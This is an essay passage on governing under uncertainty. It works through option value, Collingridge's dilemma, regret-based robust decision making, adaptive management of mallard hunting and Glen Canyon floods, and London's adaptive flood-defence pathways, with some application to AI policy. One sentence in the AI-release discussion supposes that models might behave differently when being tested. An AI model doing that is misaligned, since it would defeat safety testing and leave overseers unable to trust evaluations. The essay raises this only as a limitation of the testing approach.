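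The same calculation gives the value of better institutions. Raising *qr* from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 8 to the value of waiting on this one decision, and a monitoring agency or a working procedure for revising rules will serve many decisions. Much of the case for adaptive governance consists of proposals to raise *q* or *r*. For instance, Winter and Bullock's "radical optionality" is mainly an attempt to raise *r*. Under it, governments would prepare powers over advanced AI before knowing whether they will need them.

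Few people have measured option value, so its size in practice is hard to judge. The OECD describes a 2002 study of tropical forest in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified conserving more forest, but mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forest is worth to people in other countries. A survey at Clear Lake, Iowa, suggests that option value can be large. Corrigan and colleagues asked 158 people about paying for cleaner water, and estimated that the compensation people wanted for deciding now, instead of a year later with better information, was more than 75% of what they would pay on average. The sample was small and the questions were hypothetical, so the Costa Rican result seems the safer guide for a government that has not yet done the basic valuation.

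The 1974 result also covers only all-or-nothing choices. Suppose a firm must buy machinery before it knows what its product will sell for, but can hire workers afterwards. Expecting to learn the price later may lead it to buy more machinery, because a larger plant lets it gain more if the price is high. Economists have argued since 1980 about how often such cases overturn the rule. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) argues that the rule holds widely if "flexible" means whatever leaves the most room for later decisions, and that the true exceptions are probably unimportant in practice.

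A more serious limitation for technology is Fisher and Hanemann's assumption that the information arrives whatever the decision maker does. That is reasonable for a lake, which scientists can study while the town decides what to do about its sewage. But people learn much of what they need to know about a technology only once many of them are using it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can easily change a technology but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, changing it has become slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered its design or use, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Now the harms are obvious, but so much else depends on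 the car that changing it means changing many other things.

In the worked example, *q* rises with time while *r* falls. Suppose *q* climbs steadily from 0.2 to 0.9 as a technology spreads, and *r* drops from 0.9 to 0.2 over the same years. The product *qr* never exceeds about 0.3, far short of the 0.75 that waiting requires. A government in that position cannot solve its problem by choosing a better moment, so it has to slow the fall in *r* or speed up the rise in *q*.

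Collingridge concentrated on *r*. He thought prediction hopeless in a technology's early years, and advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where a mistake can be found quickly and cheaply, does little damage in the meantime, and costs little to fix. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that writers cite the dilemma far more often than they read his remedies, which are quite specific. He favoured many small units over a few large ones, even if that meant losing economies of scale, because large plants take a long time to build and tie up capital in specialised equipment. When nobody can tell in advance what a mistake would cost to correct, he recommended the option with the lowest fixed costs. He also wanted to keep several technologies going at once.

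He warned electricity planners in particular about a "hedging circle". Planners fear shortages, so they build for a high forecast of demand. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand grows to meet it, and the forecast appears to have been right. Small local plants and energy saving look like the riskier choice throughout.

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, makes what is probably the most damaging objection. Collingridge admits that flexibility is expensive. But if nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it or the damage a mistake would do, so nobody could say how much flexibility was worth buying. Counting options does not help either, because every decision closes some and opens others. Only the number of desirable options matters, and identifying those takes a forecast. Croy concludes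 that Collingridge cannot reject prediction altogether and still recommend flexibility. Croy instead advises people who know very little to pursue a varied set of designs, make sure that some are easy to correct, and narrow the set as their forecasts improve.

This seems right, since even in the worked example the government needed some idea of the 100, the 50 and the 0.6 to know that waiting was worth 15.

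Technological risks have proved easier to control since 1980 than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews about forty years of experience and finds that industrial countries have managed many of these risks well. Some new technologies did harm in familiar ways. Chemists know what exhaust does, for example, even when the engine is new. In other cases, such as civil aviation and nuclear power, a few competent organisations run standardised equipment with several layers of protection. Even late control often works. Americans put millions of polluting cars on the road before they began to clean them up, and deaths from coal-fired power stations in the United States fell from an estimated 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as controls tightened. The article adds that late control counts as success only if nature does not collapse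 in the meantime.

The risks that governments have handled badly involve newly discovered kinds of harm, depend heavily on how people respond to the technology, or come from capabilities too broad to define well. AI fits this description in several ways. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites research showing that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely. But *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) points out that AI, unlike space travel, mostly speeds up and transforms activities that jurisdictions already cover. A regulator of medicines or banks therefore starts with some knowledge of what can go wrong and some power to act, at least when AI is used in its own field.

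### Choosing the smallest regret

The calculations so far have needed probabilities that the parties accept, which they do not have under deep uncertainty. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, offer a method for this situation called robust decision making. (This Popper is Steven, not Karl.) It replaces the question of which strategy does best on average with the question of which strategy does tolerably well in nearly every future that anyone involved considers plausible. It works roughly as follows:

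1. The analysts ask people with different views to list the actions open to them, the uncertainties outside their control, the ways the two might interact, and the standards by which they would judge the result.
2. A computer model combines these into a large set of futures, from hundreds to millions, and runs each candidate strategy in each of them.
3. For each run, the analysts calculate the regret, which is the gap between how well the strategy did and how well the best available strategy would have done in that same future. For strategy *j* in future *f*, it is max Performance(*j*′, *f*) − Performance(*j*, *f*), where *j*′ runs over all the strategies.
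4. They pick a strategy whose regret is small across many futures and standards, and have the computer search for futures in which it fails.
5. They alter the strategy to deal with those failures and test it again, adding surprises that the participants think up. At the end they describe the futures in which it still does badly, so that the decision makers know what they are betting on.

The government's choice in the worked example is small enough to treat in this way by hand:

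| Strategy | Good case | Bad case | Average, if the good case has probability 0.6 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit now | 100 | −50 | 40 | 50 |
| Refuse for good | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Wait, learn and act on it | 85 | −15 | 45 | 15 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then commit | 85 | −65 | 25 | 65 |

A government with reliable institutions has a largest regret of only 15 if it waits, whatever the probabilities are, but the averages depend on them. If the good case had a probability of 0.9, committing now would be worth 85 and waiting only 75, so someone maximising expected value would commit, while someone minimising the largest regret would still wait. Waiting has the highest average if the good case has any probability between 0.15 and 0.7, so people whose estimates differ within that range can still agree to wait. The last row again shows the effect of poor institutions, because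 waiting and then committing blindly has a larger worst regret than committing at once.

Lempert and colleagues tried the method on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century, using a simple simulation and four standards of success. No policy fixed in advance did well across the whole range of futures. After rejecting several candidates, they settled on one that set environmental targets ten years ahead and adjusted policy every year to meet them, unless the cost went above a limit. They count strategies that change over time as "robust", and found that robust strategies usually do change. They presented the study as a demonstration and made no policy recommendations, because their colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, had stood in for the interested parties.

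The statistician Leonard Savage, who proposed minimising the largest regret, himself listed several defects in the criterion. One very unlikely disaster can dominate the result, a view held by one person counts for as much as a view held by a thousand, and participants can steer the outcome by misstating what they believe. Lempert and colleagues try to reduce these problems by looking for small regret across many futures and having the group examine the extreme ones, instead of applying the rule mechanically. Someone must still decide which futures are plausible enough to include. Lempert and colleagues recommend keeping doubtful ones, because leaving out a future that matters does more harm than including an impossible one. That is sensible, but planners in the 1980s would still have had to imagine the cod collapse before a computer could test a quota against it.

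### Where waiting loses

Option value can also favour acting early. Fisher and Hanemann applied the 1974 reasoning to a lake that takes in polluted water, where the irreversible mistake is to do nothing. As nutrients build up, algae spread and the trout decline. The trout may recover over many years if the pollution stops early, but if it stops late, another species may have taken their place and they may never return. A town that builds a treatment plant now can switch it off if the lake turns out to be hardier than people feared, whereas a plant built later may not help. Acting early therefore leaves the town better able to use what it learns.

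Acting and waiting often both close off options. In climate policy, cutting emissions spends money that can't be recovered if warming turns out to be mild, while waiting risks serious warming that is permanent. The OECD says that analysts have to account for both irreversibilities, and how they balance depends on the numbers. It also depends on what counts as irreversible. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs one way. A forum post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, suggests treating reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on how far the effects would fade by themselves and how far people could undo them. People who call for "keeping our options open" often consider only the options that one course would close off.

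A rival can also take the opportunity while a government is still studying it. In the worked example, even with perfect institutions, committing now is better if there is more than a one in twelve chance that a competitor gets there first and leaves nothing. Croy makes the same point about the race to the Moon and firms hurrying to be first to market, where a less flexible design may be the reasonable choice. Sometimes inflexibility is an advantage in itself. In the game of chicken, which the economist Thomas Schelling made famous, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who plainly cannot swerve will win if the other one still can.

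But a race can also leave every competitor worse off. Each commits based on the average outcome it expects now, because the others might commit first, so nobody waits for information that would have been worth the delay. If the project's failure would harm everyone, a government that waits alone is still exposed to that harm and gives up the gains if the project succeeds. The competitors could recover the option value by agreeing to wait together, but that agreement would itself have to be hard to break.

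Flexibility also affects people who are not rivals. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* applies the theory to firms, which can seldom recover what they spend on a factory and can usually delay building it. Uncertainty makes them wait, so stable and credible policy may encourage investment more than tax breaks do. A government that keeps its rules open to revision passes some uncertainty on to everyone who has to build under them. It can reduce this uncertainty by announcing when it will revise the rules and on what evidence.

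The formula for option value also assumes that whoever decides later will want the same things as whoever waits. If later decision makers have the opposite aims, they will refuse the project when it would do good and go ahead when it would do harm. In the worked example, with perfect information, committing now is the better choice if the chance of such successors is more than one in sixteen. The assumption matters most over long periods. According to *option value an introductory guide*, effective altruists (people who try to do good on the basis of evidence and careful reasoning) have used option value to argue for reducing the risk of human extinction, because extinction would close every other choice. The argument is strong if the survivors are likely to choose well, but much weaker if a tyrant is likely to choose for them. William MacAskill's "viatopia", a condition from which a society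 could still find its way to a very good future, depends on the same assumption.

The usual answer is to leave most choices open and close a few. Lempert and colleagues note that democracies can correct their errors only because their constitutions forbid things such as silencing minorities or ignoring election results. These limits protect *q* and *r*, since a government that silences its critics stops learning, and one that ignores elections no longer has to act on what others have learned. Binding successors to a particular policy is riskier, because the present generation may be the one with the worse motives. If Swedish legislators in the 1930s had been able to make their sterilisation programme permanent, they might well have thought they were protecting the future from less responsible people.

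## Treating policies as experiments

Waiting is worth its cost only if people learn something in the meantime, and some things they can learn only by acting. Nobody can find out how a fish stock responds to light fishing while the whole fleet is fishing it hard. Adaptive management, the method that Holling and his collaborators published in 1978, lets managers investigate such questions through decisions they have to make anyway. Its cycle has six steps:

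1. The managers and the people affected agree on an objective they can measure, such as the largest total catch over the long run.
2. Scientists write down two or more rival models of how the system will respond to management.
3. The managers choose an action, knowing what each model predicts will follow.
4. They monitor the result.
5. They give more weight to the models that predicted well and less to the others.
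6. They use the new weights to make the next decision, and the cycle starts again.

In *Conditions and Limitations on Learning in the Adaptive Management of Mallard Harvests*, Johnson, Kendall and Dubovsky (2002) set two conditions for the rival models. The best action must depend on which model is right, because otherwise there is no benefit in finding out. The models' predictions must also differ enough for the monitoring to detect the difference.

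The fifth step uses Bayes' theorem. If model *i* has weight *w*ᵢ, and *L*ᵢ is how probable the observed result was according to that model, its new weight is

*w*ᵢ*L*ᵢ / Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*L*ⱼ

where the sum runs over all the models. Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that two models of a duck population start with equal weights. The first predicts 8 million birds next spring and the second 10 million, each with a standard deviation (the typical size of the error) of 1 million. The survey then counts 9.5 million. That is 1.5 standard deviations from the first prediction and 0.5 from the second, so on a normal curve *L* is proportional to exp(−1.5²/2) = 0.32 for the first model and exp(−0.5²/2) = 0.88 for the second. The second model's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.88/(0.32 + 0.88), or about 0.73.

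Changing one number at a time shows what the method depends on:

| Change to the example | Second model's new weight |
|---|---|
| None | 0.73 |
| The same predictions and count three years running | 0.95 |
| Standard deviation of 2 million | 0.56 |
| Predictions of 8.9 and 9.1 million | 0.52 |
| Count of 14 million | more than 0.99 |

One year's count leaves plenty of doubt, and managers need about three such years to become fairly sure. If they save money on the survey and double the error, they lose most of the year's information. They also learn almost nothing from an action when the models predict nearly the same result for it. In the last row, the second model was wrong by 4 million birds, but it gets nearly all the weight because the first was wrong by even more. Managers with a poor set of models can therefore become very confident in a bad one.

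### Learning on purpose

In the passive form of adaptive management, managers choose whatever action looks best on the current weights and learn from what happens. In the active form, they count learning as part of the return, and may accept a worse result this year from an action that will separate the models. (Some writers use "passive" for a weaker procedure, in which managers follow a single preferred model and revise it as results come in.)

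The argument for the active form is that past records often mix causes together. Carl Walters, a Canadian fisheries scientist who developed the method with Holling, points out in *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems* (1997) that fishing and sea lampreys both increased in the Great Lakes at about the same time, so nobody can tell from the records how much each contributed to the collapse of the trout. Several models may fit such a history equally well yet predict completely different effects from a new policy.

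An experiment also has to be large enough to produce the effect it is meant to test. In the 1970s Walters and Ray Hilborn suspected that the sockeye salmon of the Fraser River, in British Columbia, would rebuild to much higher numbers if boats caught fewer of them, and they proposed testing this on the whole fishery. Government biologists suggested changing the number of spawning fish at only one or a few sites, which would cost the fishing industry much less. Walters and Hilborn replied that the smaller test would miss the most important effect, because salmon might return to abandoned streams only when the whole run was large. Pink salmon in the same river showed how big this effect could be. After a landslide almost eliminated them from the upper river early in the twentieth century, a few thousand reappeared in one tributary in the early 1950s, and by the late 1980s several million were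 returning.

Some experiments are too dangerous to run. Scientists have long debated whether fishing or the environment causes Pacific halibut numbers to rise and fall, and to find out, managers would have to let heavy fishing continue while the stock declined. Experiments also tend to impose losses on people now and benefit their successors, since animal populations can take a decade or two to respond. Walters notes that few experiments look worthwhile at the discount rates of 3% or more that economists usually apply. At 3%, a benefit twenty years away is valued at 55% of the same benefit today.

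Careful modelling can sometimes make an experiment unnecessary. Sturgeon in the Kootenai River stopped reproducing successfully after engineers built a dam upstream. Walters and a colleague modelled the possible causes and found that only the reduction in summer flows fitted the timing. The loss of backwater habitat would have caused the failure many years too early, and the loss of nutrients several years too late. Managers could therefore drop expensive remedies for those two losses without testing them.

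### Thirty years of duck seasons

The United States Fish and Wildlife Service has used adaptive management to set duck-hunting rules since 1995, focusing at first on mallards that breed in the middle of the continent. Biologists disagreed about whether hunting adds to total duck deaths ("additive" mortality) or whether fewer ducks then die of other causes ("compensatory" mortality). They also disagreed about how much crowding reduces breeding success. Combining two answers to each question gave four models. The most cautious model combined additive mortality with a weak effect of crowding, since such a population recovers slowly after hunting.

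The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024) describes how the Service sets duck-hunting rules each year. Staff estimate the number of ducks from aerial surveys, the harvest rate from leg bands that hunters report, and the condition of the habitat from the number of prairie ponds. A computer calculates which of a few packages of rules, from a closed season to a "liberal" one, best serves the objective for each combination of duck and pond numbers. The states then set their seasons within the chosen package. Under liberal rules, the Service expects hunters to kill about 11% of adult male mallards in the mid-continent population.

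Each model started in 1995 with a weight of 0.25. After one year, the two compensatory models had a combined weight of less than 0.0001. By 2000, the model with additive mortality and a strong effect of crowding had a weight of 0.92. Johnson and colleagues suspected that the weights were moving too fast because the calculation left out some sources of error. The Service revised the models extensively in 2002 to correct an apparent bias, and the 2003 weights were 0.91 for a weak effect of crowding and only 0.58 for additive mortality. Later data moved the weights back towards additive mortality, which made the harvest policy more conservative than in the early years, according to *Learning and adaptation in the management of waterfowl harvests* (2011). The Service now estimates the strength of both effects in one model of mid-continent mallards, which it updates every year.

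The value of this learning turned out to be small. Johnson and colleagues compared the average harvest if managers knew which of the four models was right with the average harvest under the best strategy that never updated the models' weights. The difference is the option value from the formula in the previous section, measured here in mallards harvested per year. If managers had perfect control over hunting and aimed only for a large harvest, it was about 90,000 out of 2.4 million. Under the actual objective and rules, it was about 20,000 out of 1.6 million, or just over 1%. Johnson and colleagues said they were surprised. Harvest rates under an active strategy would have differed from those under the passive strategy the Service uses by less than one percentage point on average.

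The strategy without updating did well because it still responded to the number of ducks each year. Most of the benefit evidently came from counting the birds and using a rule to tie the season to the count, and much less from finding out which theory was correct. That result depends on the four models the researchers chose, and they worried more about how ducks would behave in conditions outside past experience. It still suggests that an institution can get much of the value of adaptation from simple feedback, without experiments.

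The programme has probably helped most with politics. Johnson, Boomer and colleagues (2015), in *Multilevel learning in the adaptive management of waterfowl harvests*, credit it with reducing long-standing disputes over hunting rules. Johnson helped to develop the programme, so this is an insider's assessment, but the programme has lasted through three decades of changes in government. The pandemic stopped the surveys of mid-continent mallards in 2020 and 2021, but the programme continued, with the Service using its models to estimate the missing counts.

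Agreeing on the programme's purpose has been harder. In *Protocol and practice in the adaptive management of waterfowl harvests*, Johnson and Williams (1999) called unresolved value judgements the greatest threat to the programme. The original objective was to maximise the long-term harvest, with each harvested bird counting for less when the population was likely to fall below the goal of an international conservation plan. The Service's 2024 report gives the basic objective for mallards simply as the largest long-term harvest, subject to a limit on closures. In 2003, state representatives had asked for a guarantee that the season would stay open whenever there were at least 5.5 million mid-continent mallards. When the Service redefined that population in 2008 to exclude Alaska, its first adjusted threshold of 5.25 million would have made closed seasons 70% more frequent, so it chose 4.75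 million, which by its calculations kept the strategy's performance the same.

Managers also came to doubt that they should be maximising the size of the harvest. *Governing for Learning* (Johnson and Pine, 2026) reports that they recognised hunters cared more about taking part and enjoying the hunt. Questioning the aim in this way is double-loop learning, but managers have not yet replaced the formal objective for mid-continent mallards. Institutions have changed even more slowly. A 2012 revision of the conservation plan called for managing hunting and habitat together, but the separate authorities that run them have only set up working groups, without restructuring themselves.

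The packages themselves have also stayed essentially the same since 1997, apart from some longer season dates, and the Ducks Unlimited Podcast's *Waterfowl Harvest Management Series, Part 12* looks back on 25 years of liberal regulations. In September 2026 the estimated number of mallards reached a 33-year low (Split Reed, *Mallard Population Estimate Hits 33-Year Low*, 2026). Ducks Unlimited nonetheless expects, in its *Waterfowl Season Outlook*, that the Service will recommend liberal seasons again for 2027–28, because the harvest is sustainable according to the models and biologists blame the decline on drought and the loss of wetlands. The models and biologists may well be right, but the Service has chosen the same option for so long that it has little recent evidence about what a more restrictive one would do.

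In 2026 the Service made its decisions easier to put into effect. It had been publishing at least four rulemaking documents each year before hunting could begin, and over eight seasons it issued the last one an average of seven days before opening day. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Process for Authorizing Seasonal Migratory Game Bird Hunting* (2026) replaces these documents with a memorandum every three years, or sooner if the data justify a change. The surveys and harvest decisions remain annual. The public will probably have fewer formal chances to comment, but the Service can change course more easily with less paperwork.

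### Rarely carried out

The duck programme is unusual, because most adaptive management never gets beyond a plan. For *Adaptive management of biological systems*, Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013) searched a database of scientific articles for work on biodiversity and ecosystems. They found 1,336 articles, of which only 61 claimed to put the method into practice. Those 61 described 54 projects, only 13 of which had published monitoring data. Most of the projects were short, and the 13 varied greatly in how much of the method they used.

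*A systematic review of adaptive wildlife management* (Richardson, Mill and colleagues, 2020) later examined which steps managers leave out, concentrating on invasive mammals and other wildlife that people hunt, control or protect. It screened 3,992 articles and found 56 separate studies of vertebrates, only ten of which had all seven elements of the method. Nearly all 56 included regular monitoring, and most had clear objectives. But only 44% forecast the effects of management and estimated the uncertainty, and only 25% used the monitoring data to improve the forecasts. None of the four studies of invasive species had all seven elements. Managers of hunted and fished populations were the most likely to carry out the main steps, perhaps because a harvest earns money that can pay for them.

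These figures show how seldom people carry out adaptive management. There is much less evidence on how well it works when they do. Richardson and colleagues identified 16 studies in which managers set objectives and changed their approach in response to monitoring. Eight met their objectives, four met them partly, three failed and one did not report the outcome. That is a respectable record, but managers may be less likely to publish failures, and ordinary management might have met the same objectives.

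Walters's own experience, which critics often cite as evidence against the method, also mostly concerns projects that never started. He had taken part in 25 planning exercises over twenty years. Seven led to large experiments, and only two of those had adequate controls and replication. In two other cases the planners could not think of a practical experiment, and the rest disappeared or got stuck in modelling. A decade later, *Is adaptive management helping to solve fisheries problems?* counted more than 100 attempts and called most of them failures "in the sense that no experimental management program was ever implemented".

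The GEF Independent Evaluation Office, which assesses the work of the Global Environment Facility (an international fund for environmental projects), found that underperforming projects were more likely to recover if they adapted early and comprehensively. It studied 202 such projects using project records, case studies and interviews. Of these, 141 had closed, 38 were still running, and the rest had been cancelled or dropped. Adaptation may not have caused the recoveries, since capable managers may be better both at adapting early and at rescuing projects. The evaluators also seem to use "adaptation" to mean correcting a project along the way, which is looser than testing rival models. Because they studied only underperforming projects, they could not show whether adaptation prevents trouble.

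The experimental floods at Glen Canyon Dam, on the Colorado River in Arizona, show how a completed experiment can correct an assumption and change policy. The dam traps sand that once rebuilt the beaches of the Grand Canyon downstream. In the spring of 1996, the government released a week-long flood to see whether high water would lift sand off the riverbed and leave it on the banks. Beaches grew within days, but many soon eroded. Scientists also found that much of the sand had come from older sandbars, because the riverbed held less than they had assumed. Managers therefore timed later floods to follow storms that wash fresh sand in from tributaries, and in 2012 the government adopted a standing protocol for this.

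The Grand Canyon experiment was still weak by laboratory standards, because there was no second river to compare it with. The protocol also came sixteen years after the first flood. Walters estimated that restoring seasonal high flows on rivers such as the Colorado would cost several million dollars a year in lost electricity at each dam.

### Why managers avoid it

*Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?* (Walters 2007) attributes most failures of adaptive management to three causes. Agencies lacked the resources for the extra monitoring, decision makers were unwilling to admit uncertainty, and nobody was prepared to do all the hard work of setting up a new programme.

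Johnson and Pine attribute the reluctance to admit uncertainty to how agencies treat their staff. An official who runs an experiment must publicly admit that nobody knows the answer, and if it goes badly, everyone can see who chose it. Ordering another study carries neither risk. Agencies also tend to promote people who follow procedure and avoid conflict, so over time their leadership becomes less suited to learning from mistakes. On this view, the failures are predictable even if everyone involved is competent and honest.

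The reservoir behind Glen Canyon Dam has fallen, so warmer water passes through the dam, and smallmouth bass, a non-native predator, may establish themselves downstream in the Grand Canyon. According to Johnson and Pine, officials under pressure to act want one authoritative prediction of how bad the invasion will be and which measure will stop it. Johnson and Pine recommend that officials instead state rival hypotheses, monitor whatever would distinguish them, and write down beforehand how the response will change with the results.

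Research can be a respectable way to put off a decision. In seven of Walters's 25 cases, the planning workshop led to years of data collection and ever more detailed computer models, but no experimental policy. One agency's representative dismissed the workshop's models as "toy models" that "real models" would eventually replace. Walters argued that extra detail can make predictions worse, because each added part needs numbers that nobody has measured well. He also accused scientists and managers of protecting their existing programmes. Some conflicts, though, were between conservationists. In the Florida Everglades, the snail kite, a rare bird, had done well under the existing water management, so an experiment to restore natural flows might harm it.

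Legal duties have not reliably solved the problem. California's law on marine reserves required managers to evaluate them adaptively, and many people took part in choosing the sites. But Walters, in *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes*, says there was little commitment to the monitoring that would show which reserves do any good. The law can also prevent adaptation. European countries protected the barnacle goose when it was rare, and it is now the most abundant goose on the continent. Månsson, Eriksson and colleagues, in *Understanding and overcoming obstacles in adaptive management*, report that this protection makes it impossible to set a goal of reducing the population, although people may hunt much less common geese.

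Månsson and colleagues counted the obstacles described in 65 papers on wildlife management. Of those supported by some evidence, 73% were problems within the management process itself, such as shortages of money or vague objectives. Laws and institutions accounted for 14%, and the difficulty of the ecosystem for 13%. These counts measure how often researchers mentioned a problem, not how much damage it did. Still, it seems that more ecological knowledge alone would not remove most of the obstacles.

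Even a programme that collects good data may have no rule for how the results should change its decisions. Johnson and Pine describe a typical restoration project labelled adaptive that has no written hypotheses, too little money for monitoring, and no statement of what managers will do if the results differ from what they expect. Years later, it "has data but no learning". The duck programme avoids this because its computed strategy specifies in advance a season for every possible count.

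Johnson and Pine recommend keeping a running record of each decision and the reasons for it, rewarding managers who change course in response to evidence, and giving one trained person the job of coordinating the process. These proposals come from long experience, but nobody appears to have tested whether agencies that adopt them learn more. The duck programme also had advantages that these reforms cannot supply. The Service already had to set a season every year, had surveys going back to the 1950s, and had clear legal authority over the hunt.

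### Which decisions come round again

Johnson and Pine would have agencies answer seven questions before they call a programme adaptive management:

1. Does the decision maker have the legal authority to deal with the problem?
2. Does the decision recur?
3. Can people with conflicting values compromise enough to agree on measurable objectives?
4. Can they list a limited number of possible actions?
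5. Can scientists build plausible models of how the system will respond, and put numbers on the uncertainties that matter to the choice?
6. Can monitoring show the state of the system, test the predictions and measure progress?
7. Can the managers change later decisions in response to what they learn?

If any answer is no, they advise considering another method. They also rule out problems where the uncertainty is negligible or deep, and are wary of those where many decision makers pursue their own aims. Excluding deep uncertainty is a severe restriction, because such uncertainty is the main reason people give for preferring adaptation to long-range planning. The mathematics of adaptive management does not apply there, because without a list of plausible models there are no weights to update. Adaptive governance can still help through wide monitoring and rules that are easy to revise.

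The second question rules out much of what people most want to know about the future. In the illustrative example, one count raised the better model's weight only to 0.73, and that increase is useful only if the managers will face a similar choice again. The choice can also recur across places instead of over time, as when a government with hundreds of similar lakes tries different rules on them in the same year.

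Governments make some decisions repeatedly during a technological transition and others only once. As cars spread, they had to set speed limits on thousands of roads, and they could change those limits. In 1961 and 1962, Sweden enforced a speed limit on some days but not on comparable ones, and recorded fewer accidents on the days with a limit. It could not have tested its 1967 switch from driving on the left to driving on the right by alternating days.

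Among decisions about AI, those about its use in ordinary institutions are best suited to experiment. Thousands of hospitals, schools and benefits offices have to decide whether their staff should use a given tool, and for what. An authority could predict the tool's effect on errors and waiting times, introduce it in some offices first, and extend or withdraw it according to the results. Programmes to retrain workers are also suitable because they run in many towns and take new applicants every year. At the other extreme, a company that publishes a powerful model for anyone to download cannot take it back, so anything learned from the release comes too late to change that decision.

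AI companies regularly decide whether to release new models, but each model differs from the last, so a safety finding about one may not hold for the next. Knowledge about the safety tests themselves is more likely to carry over. Before each release, testers can write down how they expect the model to behave, then compare this with what users later report to learn which tests to trust. This works only as long as new models do not learn to behave differently when they are being tested.

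Rapid change is a further difficulty. Månsson and colleagues warn that stepwise learning may be too slow to keep up even with changes in climate and land use. Johnson and colleagues had to assume that the best model of mallards would stay the best, or change slowly enough for the weights to follow. Ducks breed once a year, and three annual rounds of learning are a small part of the programme's life. After three such rounds with an AI tool, people might understand it well, but it might no longer be in use.

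Running trials in many places at once saves time, but it brings back the problem of scale from the Fraser River. A trial in ten hospitals can show whether an AI tool reads scans accurately, but not how young doctors will learn to read them once every hospital has the tool.

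## Deciding in advance when to change course

A city replaces its main flood barrier perhaps once in a century, so it cannot try one design, watch the result and adjust. It also cannot know how high the sea will be when the present barrier wears out. Adaptive pathways planning is a method for such decisions. Planners work out what conditions would make the present policy stop working, what they could do instead, and how early they would have to start. They then commit only to the first step.

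*Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Dutch version began after new climate scenarios forced changes to regulations and plans based on the old ones. Haasnoot and other researchers asked how much sea-level rise the existing defences could take, rather than the usual question of how high the sea would be in 2100. If a dyke can take a rise of 50 cm, it can do so under every scenario, and the scenarios differ only in when the sea will have risen that far.

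A typical plan takes six steps:

1. The planners and the people affected agree on what would count as failure, such as a yearly chance of flooding above a legal limit.
2. They find the condition under which the present defences would fail by that standard. This is the threshold.
3. They list the measures they could take instead, how much further change each could cope with, and which later measures it would rule out.
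4. They join the measures into alternative sequences. Many planners draw these as a metro map, with stations where a city can change lines.
5. They choose a first step that is useful soon and leaves several lines open.
6. They pick indicators to monitor and set a trigger for each later decision, early enough for the new measure to be working before the old one fails.

The sixth step depends on the lead time, which is usually much longer than construction itself. In New Zealand, Kāpiti Coast District Council's *Coastal hazards adaptation decision-making framework* requires a trigger to leave time for consulting residents, obtaining consents and arranging funding, as well as for construction.

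### Margin, speed and lead time

Suppose a flood wall has a margin of *M* millimetres left before it stops giving enough protection, the sea is rising by *v* millimetres a year, and a replacement takes *L* years from decision to operation. The wall will fail in *M*/*v* years, so the decision is due in

*M*/*v* − *L* years.

With 30 cm of margin and a rise of 5 mm a year, the wall fails in 60 years. Because the lead time is 30 years, the decision is due in 30. If the rise doubles to 10 mm a year, the wall's remaining life halves to 30 years and the decision is due now.

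Planners can also set the trigger as a water level. The decision is due when the remaining margin falls to *vL*, which is 15 cm at 5 mm a year and 30 cm at 10 mm. A trigger based on the slower rate can therefore come too late. Suppose the city sets it at 15 cm, and the rate of rise doubles after 15 years. The sea has risen 7.5 cm by then, and the remaining margin of 22.5 cm is still above the trigger. But at the new rate the wall will fail in 22.5 years and a replacement takes 30, so the decision is already seven and a half years overdue.

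The city therefore has to monitor the speed of the rise as well as the level, and to base its trigger on the fastest rise it considers plausible. But if it decides now because the rise might reach 10 mm a year, and the rise stays at 5, it will have chosen 30 years earlier than it needed to, without what it would have learned in that time. Shortening the lead time lets the city learn more before it has to decide. Buying the land and settling the design in advance might cut *L* from 30 years to 20. The decision would then be due in 40 years at the slower rate and in 10 at the faster one.

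### London's flood defences

The Thames Barrier is a row of movable gates across more than 500 metres of river in east London. The Environment Agency, the public body that runs it, closes the gates when a storm pushes water up the estuary from the North Sea. In 2002 the agency began a six-year study of how to protect London until 2100, at a cost of about £16 million. It estimated that upgrading or replacing the barrier would cost between £1.6 billion and £5.3 billion. The right choice depended on how much extreme water levels would rise by 2100. The agency's central estimate was 90 cm. Its first estimate of the worst case was 4.2 metres, which it later reduced to 2.7 metres.

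Thames Estuary 2100, the plan that followed in 2012, sets out several routes. The most modest is to improve the existing barrier and walls, which would cope with a rise of about 2.3 metres. The most drastic is a new barrage, which London would need if the first worst-case guess came true. The routes are the same until the rise passes about 50 cm. The agency could therefore start by maintaining and raising the existing walls, which was worth doing on any route, and leave the choice of barrier until about 2050.

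The Environment Agency monitors ten indicators, and its ten-year monitoring review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), covers each one. They include sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences, the number of barrier closures, the people and property at risk, and public attitudes to flooding. According to the agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, staff check the indicators every five years and update the whole plan every ten.

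Different parts of the system have different thresholds. The barrier and the walls downstream of it have to withstand a storm tide with a one in a thousand chance in any year. The walls upstream have to be high enough that the agency doesn't need to close the barrier on ordinary high tides. It limits closures to an average of 50 a year, because more would leave too little time for maintenance and shipping. Between mid-2013 and mid-2014 it closed the barrier 50 times, although it had closed it five times or fewer in all but eight years since 1982. The review found no statistically significant upward trend, so a trigger based on a single year's closures would have gone off because of that winter's weather.

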